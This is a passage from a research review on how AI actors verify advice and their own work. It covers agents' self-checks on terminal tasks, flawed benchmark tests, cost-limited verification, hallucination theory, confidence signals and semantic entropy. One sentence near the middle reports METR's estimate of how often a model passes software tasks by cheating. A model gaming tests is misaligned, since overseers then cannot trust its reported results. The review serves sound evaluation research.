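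Training can improve advice that the actor cannot test. In another task, the models wrote reviews for five users, whose preferred lengths were not in the prompt. The actor could not tell whether the adviser was right about a user's preference. Early in training the adviser made preferences up, but by the end its advice was close to the true ones, and the reviews scored 0.94 out of 1. The score was based on comparing each review's length with the user's preference, an external check that was available only during training.

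Being able to check answers is not enough if the adviser has nothing to add. On the MATH-500 benchmark, which has an answer key, a trained 7-billion-parameter adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the adviser had nothing to learn that GPT-4o mini didn't already know.

The same limit appears in translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. A trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of similarity to the reference translation, but raised the stronger GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8. Anthropic likewise notes that its tool helps less as the actor's capability approaches the adviser's.

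### A game that refuses wrong moves

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, compared pairs of agents with and without a checker. The agents worked from opposite sides of a simulated table to sort objects into four corner bins. Each agent had half of the clues (for example, that two objects belong in the same row) and could reach only its own side and the middle, so each both acted and advised.

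At each turn the agent proposed four actions. The checker, a program, discarded those that broke the rules or contradicted what the agent knew, and the agent took the first one left. With the checker, GPT-4o's success rate over 300 games rose from 51% to 80%. Success rates rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across the models and forms of communication that Peng and colleagues tested.

This comes close to the experiment described above, but the checker evaluated the agent's next action, not the truth of its partner's messages. It also made some inferences for the agent. For example, if A had to be in the same row as B, and B in the same row as C, the checker inferred that A and C had to share a row and rejected moves that broke this new rule.

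These deductions account for most of the gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, a simpler checker that only tested whether a move was physically possible raised success from 58.7% to 65.7%, while the full checker raised it to 89.3%. Peng and colleagues describe the full version as the hardest to adapt to other tasks, because each new domain needs its own algorithm.

The game itself also rejected wrong placements, with or without the checker. Two Llama models that could not exchange messages kept trying bins until the game accepted one, and solved 81% and 85% of games without the checker. Llama pairs that could communicate solved at most 59%. When people played with the models and the checker was on, they solved 91.1% of games with a silent partner and 92.2% with one that could both ask and tell. However, the silent partner made nearly twice as many rejected placements.

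So a cheap and reliable check can make advice unnecessary, at least where a wrong attempt costs no more than a move.

### Why two copies of a model can do worse than one

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) looks like a counterexample to the claim that verifiability makes collaboration work. It tested 32 models on small mazes, first alone and then each in conversation with a copy of itself. Each agent saw a map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. A third model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program compared it with the true maze.

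The experimenters also gave a single model both partial maps, to separate the difficulty of the maze from the difficulty of working together. Almost all the models did worse in pairs than alone. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means making no progress, pairs of o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39, although each model could solve the mazes alone.

Many failures began with a misunderstanding about how to describe the map. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave each position as row and column, and the other as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) were the same in both systems, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. When its partner seemed to contradict a correct observation the first agent had made about its own map, the first agent gave up the observation and endorsed a move into a wall.

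When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. A single opening message from o3, which laid out a clear coordinate system, also substantially improved conversations that GPT-4.1-mini then finished with a copy of itself. Bringing o3 in later helped less, because it tended to imitate the looser style GPT-4.1-mini had already set.

These results show that a task with a checkable outcome does not always suit collaboration. They are weaker evidence about actors that can test advice, because the agents could only partly verify their work. Only the grading program had the complete maze, and the agents received no feedback on their moves, so a step into a wall looked to them like any other step.

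Agents sometimes caught a mistake when they had something to check against. Gemini-2.5-flash told Grok-3-mini that a square was a wall. Grok-3-mini replied that the map Gemini had sent earlier showed the same square as open, and Gemini said it had misread its own map. Anthropic's tool avoids much of the difficulty by forwarding the original transcript, so the actor doesn't have to describe its situation and the two models don't have to agree on coordinates.

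### Exchanging probabilities instead of answers

An October 2026 follow-up tried to improve the messages themselves. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, argue that agents lose too much information when each one only names its preferred action. They illustrate the loss with a simplified decision in which three hidden values, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The chance that "yes" is the right decision is

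0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. If they exchange probabilities, the conversation goes like this:

- Alice does not know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her. She reports 0.70.
- Bob can infer from 0.70 that b₁ is +1. He adds the second term, which is −0.15, and reports 0.55.
- Alice can infer from 0.55 that b₂ is −1. She adds the third term, −0.10, and arrives at 0.45, so the better decision is "no".

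If they exchange only decisions, Alice starts with "yes". Bob answers "yes" whatever the value of b₂, so Alice learns nothing from him and they settle on "yes". With these weights, exchanging only decisions leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

The argument assumes that the reported probabilities are accurate, but language models often report inaccurate ones. In the maze task, Shi and colleagues had four GPT models exchange stated probabilities for the next move. Three of the models did no better than when they exchanged only moves, and the fourth improved slightly.

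The experimenters then trained a small neural network to correct the stated probabilities, using 100 mazes for which they knew the right moves. On 30 other mazes, after four rounds of messages, every model's success rate was at least twice as high with the corrected probabilities as with the uncorrected ones. As with the trained advisers, the external check, here against the known moves, took place before the consultation.

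The correction was partly simple. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal odds of down and right worked about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule, so the network had probably learned something beyond the layout of the mazes.

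Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano exchange full written responses. Both solved almost none of the mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it worked alone with the complete map.

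## How many errors get past the checks that acting models run?

Unlike the agents in the maze experiments, which had no way to test a move, an actor working at a command line can usually write a test, run it and read the result. An error can still get past the actor in four ways. Suppose again that an adviser has given the actor a wrong name, `load_file`, and the actor has used it in a program.

| How the check fails | Example |
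|---|---|
| The actor does not run it | The actor submits the program without executing it |
| It tests the wrong property | The test confirms that the program starts, but never reaches the line that reads a file |
| It shares the answer's mistaken assumption | The test replaces the library with a stand-in that the actor wrote, which has a function called `load_file` |
| The actor ignores the result | The error message appears in a long log, and the actor submits the program anyway |

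All of these raise f, the chance that a wrong answer passes the checks, but they need different remedies. For example, running more tests against the stand-in library would never reveal the wrong name.

### How agents check their first complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten models through the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. An agent's final score includes any corrections it made along the way, so it doesn't show what the agent's checks caught. The researchers therefore went back to the moment when each agent first had a complete solution:

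1. Each model attempted every task three times, which produced about 2,670 recordings.
2. Three models acting as judges read each recording and marked the command that completed the first solution. They also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks showed an error, no error or nothing usable. They did not know whether the agent had passed the task.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system, then ran the benchmark's official grader.

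In one recording, an agent's first formal proof that n + m = m + n failed the grader. The agent checked the proof by compiling it, and the compiler rejected a line. The agent corrected it, and the new version compiled and passed.

| Measure | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Agents that ran a check after completing a solution | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check showed an error | 61.4% |
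| Error results that were right | 92.7% |
| Right solutions in which the check showed no error | 90.3% |
| No-error results that were right | 51.5% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

Agents almost always ran a check, although their basic instructions did not tell them to test a finished solution. The errors these checks reported were nearly always real, but solutions that passed were right only about half the time.

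The no-error figure matters most because a false acceptance gives the actor a reason to stop looking, while a false alarm just causes some extra work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured both kinds of harm in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, with each request starting from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agents never learned the results.

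On average, the agents completed about 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains of requests. They failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it followed an undetected failure than when they worked on the same request in the developers' own code. False alarms did much less damage. When the experimenters told two of the models that correct work had failed, about 98% of the resulting repairs left it working.

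### Why stronger models' checks miss more

The reliability of a no-error result depends on how often the first solution is right, as the acceptance formula predicts. With the averages above and 32% of first solutions right, the formula gives a reliability of 52%, almost exactly what Luo and colleagues measured, though individual models differ widely.

| Model | First solution right | Errors exposed | No-error results right | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
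|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, exposed a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did. But when its checks found no error, its solution was still much less likely to be correct, because so few of its first solutions were right. The stronger models may have exposed a smaller share of their errors because those errors were harder to see, which would fit Iyengar's finding that a strong model's wrong programs pass tests more often.

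The judges classified only the first round of checks, and agents often kept working afterwards, so the low figures for no-error results do not mean that a third or more of these models' finished work was wrong because of errors the checks missed. GPT-5.5 gained 29 points between its first and final solutions. Repairs to errors that the first round exposed account for about 19 of those points (51% wrong × 50% exposed × 75% repaired). Most of the other 10 presumably came from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later.

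The classification favors the agents by counting an error as exposed if it is visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. It is harsh on them in counting the mere confirmation that a file exists as a check that found no error, so the 52% describes the checks agents chose to run, not what a thorough test would achieve. On 20 recordings that people had reviewed, each judge's labels matched the corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time, although most of the final labels required two judges to agree.

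The unrepaired half includes both results that agents ignored and faults they tried and failed to fix, because of the rule about visible errors. The experiments by Cuadron and Gupta suggest that failed repairs make up a large part of that half. They told agents that their work had failed, and the agents fixed only a third to a half of the failures in one round. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the message for up to eight rounds raised the share from 30% to between 54% and 59%. A single message naming the failing tests achieved as much as about three rounds of the bare message. An agent told that its work is wrong may still be unable to identify which part to change.

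### Training a model to check its own solutions

A common way to improve a small model is to train it on complete recordings of a stronger model, the teacher, doing the same tasks. The recordings show the teacher checking and repairing its own solutions, but the small model will later have to check solutions with different mistakes.

Luo and colleagues therefore let the small model work until it had a complete solution, then handed the session to the teacher, GLM-5.2. The teacher checked the solution, repaired any faults and checked it again. They kept only the sessions that passed the official grader and trained the small model to imitate only the teacher's part of them. They call the method Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation.

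| Model | Before training | Trained on complete teacher sessions | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The figures are average success rates on TerminalBench 2.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not among the training tasks, training the 9B model to imitate complete sessions cut its score from 62.0% to 36.1%, while the new method left it at 59.8%.

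Better checking explains only part of the gain. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions, which the training did not target directly, and 7.2 points came from what the models did afterwards. Those 7.2 points reflect both catching more errors and repairing more of them.

The teacher's instructions included a rule that a check must not take its expected result from the program it is checking. Otherwise, the program and the check can agree and both be wrong.

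### A date that the program and its test both misread

A London supplier sends a file of invoices, each payable within 30 days. One is dated 03/04/2026. A model must write a program that lists when each payment is due. The supplier means 3 April, so the payment is due on 3 May. The model assumes that the month comes first, reads the date as 4 March, and writes a program that gives 3 April as the due date.

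The model then writes a test. It works out the expected due date on the same assumption and gets 3 April. The program also returns 3 April, so the test passes.

| Test | Where the expected result comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 is due on 3 April | The model's own reading | Passes |
| 04/04/2026 is due on 4 May | Both readings | Passes |
| The program accepts 25/04/2026 | The supplier's file | Fails if the program rejects a 25th month |
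| 03/04/2026 is due on 3 May | The due date printed on the supplier's invoice | Fails |

Checking the printed invoice exposes the error, because its due date does not depend on how the model reads the file. Running the program on the whole file might also expose it, because about 60% of the dates in a year have a day above 12, which can't be a month. However, some date-reading software switches to the other order when the first number is too large to be a month. It would read 25/04 correctly and 03/04 wrongly, without an error message.

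A second model doesn't protect against an error if it sees the program first and copies the assumption. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that a separate verifier write its tests from the specification before it sees the code. They planted 46 faults in three programs and compared such verifiers' tests with those written by the model that built the programs. A verifier starting from a fresh context caught more of the faults than the builder's tests did, but it occasionally wrote a test that required a wrong result. Using another company's model as the verifier did not increase the number caught.

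In the invoice example, though, a verifier that sees only "03/04/2026" might also assume the month comes first. It needs the printed invoice, or at least must flag the format as ambiguous and request clarification. The verifiers that Sion and April tested did reveal ambiguities in the specifications.

Handing over the finished code for review works less well. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether a program was correct, they were right 53% of the time. The more lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of wrong programs, and the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones.

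### Shared assumptions or incomplete tests?

In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests along with its code and revises both until they agree. Most of the agent's failed programs passed its own tests and failed only the hidden ones. The agent could have misread the task in both the code and the tests, as with the invoice date, or its tests could have left something out.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) suggests that errors get through because the tests are incomplete, at least when the specification is clear. For all but two of the models, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, so the models had mostly understood what the software should do. Yet the tests caught only 38% to 56% of the faults the experimenters had planted. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's programs were correct, but its tests still missed many planted faults.

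Agents also tend to test what they have just changed. For all but one of the models Cuadron and Gupta tested, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the request had not mentioned. Rerunning the project's older tests would catch these errors when those tests cover the part that broke.

### Tests written by people also fail

A benchmark's hidden tests can also be wrong, even though they do not come from the model under test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. Three software experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

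In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. One problem involved adding support for type annotations to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

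These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had often failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500. For the same reason, the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions but unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. This audit did find false acceptances. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI develops models that these benchmarks score, but readers can check the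 flaws in the examples it published.

The audits matter for the experiments above because Luo and colleagues treat the official grader's verdicts as correct. If the grader rejects some right solutions, some of the errors that agents seemed to miss were not errors, and the agents' no-error results were more reliable than the reported 52%. If it accepts some wrong solutions, those results were less reliable.

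A model can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

### Checking only some of the answers

A reliable check may be too expensive to run on every answer. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe a way to decide when to pay for one. Answers arrive one at a time, and the method handles each as follows:

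1. It picks one of several cheap judges, favouring those that have recently given good results for their cost.
2. The judge scores the answer. The method combines this score with the share of the model's other attempts at the question that gave the same answer.
3. It accepts answers with high combined scores, rejects those with low ones, and sends the rest to the expensive check.
4. It also sends a small random sample of the accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, and adjusts its thresholds according to the results.

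Without the random sample, the method would never detect wrong answers that a cheap judge confidently accepted. An actor that investigates only failed tests similarly misses errors that pass the tests.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question and two small Qwen models served as cheap judges. The targets were to accept at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 20% of right ones. On MATH benchmark problems, an earlier single-judge method accepted 77% of wrong answers with one Qwen model and 58% with the other. The new method accepted 16% and used the expensive check on about a fifth of the answers. It met both targets on all four sets of questions, at a lower total cost than the earlier method with either judge.

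Hajihashemi and Shen also prove a guarantee that does not depend on which questions arrive or how good the judges are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted is no more than the target plus a margin that shrinks as more answers arrive. For one judge, part of that margin is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)),

where N is the number of wrong answers the judge has handled and q is the smallest chance that the method runs the expensive check on an answer.

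With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, this part of the margin is 0.30 after 1,000 wrong answers, so with a 20% target, the guaranteed limit on the share of wrong answers that get through is still at least 50%. After 100,000 wrong answers, this part of the margin falls to 0.03. The MATH experiment had only 2,000 answers, right and wrong together, so its measured rates are more informative than the guarantee.

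The guarantee limits f, but the reliability of an accepted answer also depends on the share of incoming answers that are right.

It also assumes that the resource-intensive check is correct. For the logic puzzles and algebra problems, that check was a program that compared each answer with the known solution. For MATH and the factual questions, it was GPT-4o's judgment, so the guarantee only limits how often the method accepts answers that GPT-4o would reject. Wrong answers that GPT-4o would accept aren't counted as errors.

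## Why do confident errors look the same as correct answers?

An actor that can't check the adviser's answer can still look for signs of doubt. It can ask how sure the adviser is, repeat the question, or tell the adviser to reconsider. These methods work only if wrong answers differ from right ones in a way the actor can observe, which depends largely on where the error came from.

### How training produces plausible errors

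In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that the resulting base model would make confident errors even if every statement in that text were true. Their proof links producing statements to judging whether a statement is valid.

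Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, and err the chance that the base model produces a false one. The judging test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false statements, drawn evenly from E. To use the base model as a judge, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If m is the share of the test that this judge gets wrong, then

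err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' total share of the training text.

The inequality follows from the two mistakes the judge can make:

- If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes produce it.
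- If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability, and the missing probability must go elsewhere. In a calibrated model, it can't go to the statements above the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to false ones.

The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

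Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. By the inequality, the model's error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

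For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is then 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

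The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which would tend to make the model err more. The argument is informative only if false statements greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down would improve the model's training score.

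A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and useless as a model of the text. The result therefore doesn't show that errors are inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that used a database of fixed answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make an error.

Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and found one. A model can also learn a falsehood that its training text repeats.

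### Why further training leaves guesses in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and judge progress largely by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

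Training a model to score well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, and it doesn't reward wording a guess differently from a known fact. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits this explanation but doesn't show that the grading caused the change. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under different grading rules to compare the results.

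Asking a model the same question several times can expose some confident errors but not others. A model that guesses a birthday will probably name another date when asked again, but one that learned a false date from its training text may repeat that date every time.

### Stated confidence and wording

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for warning signs in a system already in wide use, a language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. They tested it on trivia and general-knowledge questions, 110 questions with a false premise (such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist), and 310 texts to summarize.

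On the factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, scored between 0.47 and 0.52.

The model gave a confident answer to 69% of the questions with a false premise, compared with 7% to 26% for the other models. Yet it refused to summarize 18% of the harmless texts, none of which the other models refused, so making it more or less cautious overall could not fix both problems.

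Pandey and colleagues tested whether a reader could tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones by their appearance. They took 3,019 high-confidence answers and recorded 15 features of each, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57.

They describe this result as statistically equivalent to chance, which slightly overstates it. The 95% interval for the first classifier runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5. Their equivalence test only ruled out an AUROC of 0.60 or more, which they had set as the minimum for a useful filter. So the wording carries a faint signal, but it is too weak for an actor to rely on.

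Asking the model several times worked better:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging relative to checking phrases in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the reply | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Answer length helps detect errors in mathematics, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. A trivia answer involves little reasoning, so its length is almost useless for judging difficulty.

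An app can withhold doubtful answers by checking whether several samples from the model agree. On 103 factual questions, the model gave 44 right answers and 59 confident wrong ones. After the experimenters withheld answers on which the five samples disagreed too much, 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones remained. Accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%, but the app would answer only 28% of the questions and lose nearly half of its right answers. Each question also takes five times as much computation, which matters for a phone's battery.

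Pandey and colleagues audited a small model and did not record which version they tested, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a large commercial model gives wrong advice. Their method would still work on any model that a developer can question repeatedly.

### Semantic entropy

To measure agreement, a program must recognise that "The new name is `load_file`" and "They renamed it to `load_file`" mean the same thing. An earlier method by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, does this in three steps:

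1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges in light of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate how widely the total probability is spread over the groups.

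If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

When the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can take their place. For the question about the renamed function, this gives:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All name `load_file`, in different words | 0 |
| Nine name `load_file`, one names `open_file` | 0.33 |
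| Four name `load_file`, three `open_file`, two `load_text`, one `get_file` | 1.28 |
| Ten different names | 2.30 |

A measure based on the exact words would treat the first row as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics, with six open models of the time. The method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

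The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Advice often contains many claims, so the method needs an extra step for longer text. For biographies written by GPT-4, a program split each paragraph into separate claims, and a model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered those questions from scratch, and claims whose answers varied were more likely to be false.

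Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They say it does not address answers that are consistently wrong, for example because a model learned a common misconception. In the first row of the table, for instance, the entropy is 0 whether `load_file` is the right name or a mistake that the adviser makes every time.

### Errors that a model repeats

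Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these self-consistent errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the most likely answer was wrong, they counted the error as self-consistent when all 15 others meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

They then tested four ways of detecting errors, on four open models and two sets of questions (trivia and science). The detectors used the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, semantic entropy, or a probe trained on the model's internal activations. The averages across the eight combinations are:

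| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary, so the method tends to rank the error as less suspect than those answers. The fall in the other detectors' scores is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Errors that a model repeats also look more like correct answers in its token probabilities and internal activations.

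This problem seems to persist in larger models. On the science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and the Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The largest of these models are much weaker than current commercial ones, so the trend may not continue.

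To improve detection, Tan and colleagues used a second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe uses the verifier's activations to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

The method uses a second model because it may not share the first model's error. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The experimenters choose λ by testing different values on a separate set of questions.

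For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama3.1-70B as verifier raised it to 0.879 with λ = 0.85, but the verifier's probe alone reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. Much of the gain from a large verifier therefore comes from having a stronger model read the answer. A verifier with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC to 0.845, although its probe alone was no better than the first model's.

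The verifier needs only the text of the answer, so an actor could use the verifier's half of the method to check advice from a commercial model whose activations it cannot read. Someone would first have to train the probe on answers known to be right or wrong.

### Familiar words with an unfamiliar meaning

Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) examines one possible cause that an experimenter can control, the absence of a definition from the text the model sees. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also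 saw the definition.

Wu and Xiao built multiple-choice questions of this kind from invented company vocabularies, commercial contracts and other sources. With the invented vocabularies, they could compare three kinds of word. These are the error rates without the definitions:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
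| Word with its usual meaning | 15% | 4% |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words they could never have seen. An invented word looks unfamiliar, but nothing about "Trademarks" shows that its usual meaning is wrong.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's first answers were wrong on 229 of 761 questions about these vocabularies. When Wu and Xiao drew ten more answers to each question, all ten repeated the mistake in 93 cases. Taking the majority answer still left 142 of the 229 wrong.

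Its confidence also predicted errors poorly. On 456 of the questions, disagreement among the ten answers and stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.62. For redefined common words, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence.

Jev, the system whose high-confidence errors an earlier audit counted, reports a confidence score with every answer. The score distinguished correct answers from errors better when the prompt included the missing information. Without definitions, its AUROC was 0.64 on both the invented vocabularies and contracts. With explanations of the terms written from the sources, it rose to 0.82 and 0.87, respectively. However, the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the AUROCs with and without them describe different sets of errors. Wu and Xiao did not measure GPT-6-astra's confidence.

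DeepSeek V4 Flash could not supply the missing definitions itself. Giving it the original definitions raised its accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. When it instead wrote its own explanation of each term before answering, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

In a consultation, the actor may have the whole contract while the adviser has only one clause. Sending the definitions along with the clause is then more useful than asking how sure the adviser is. On the contract questions, adding the definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones, perhaps partly because some definitions refer to other parts of the document.

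Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the key for 18 questions about the invented vocabularies but only 13 about contracts, so the results for the invented vocabularies are more reliable. The questions were written to test redefined terms, so they do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

### Asking a model to reconsider

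An adviser could also reread its answer and correct it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with models of the time. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after two rounds of review:

| Model | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
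|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains because the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The answer key was a perfect external check, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this check, GPT-3.5's scores rose to 84.3% and 89.7% on the two sets of questions.

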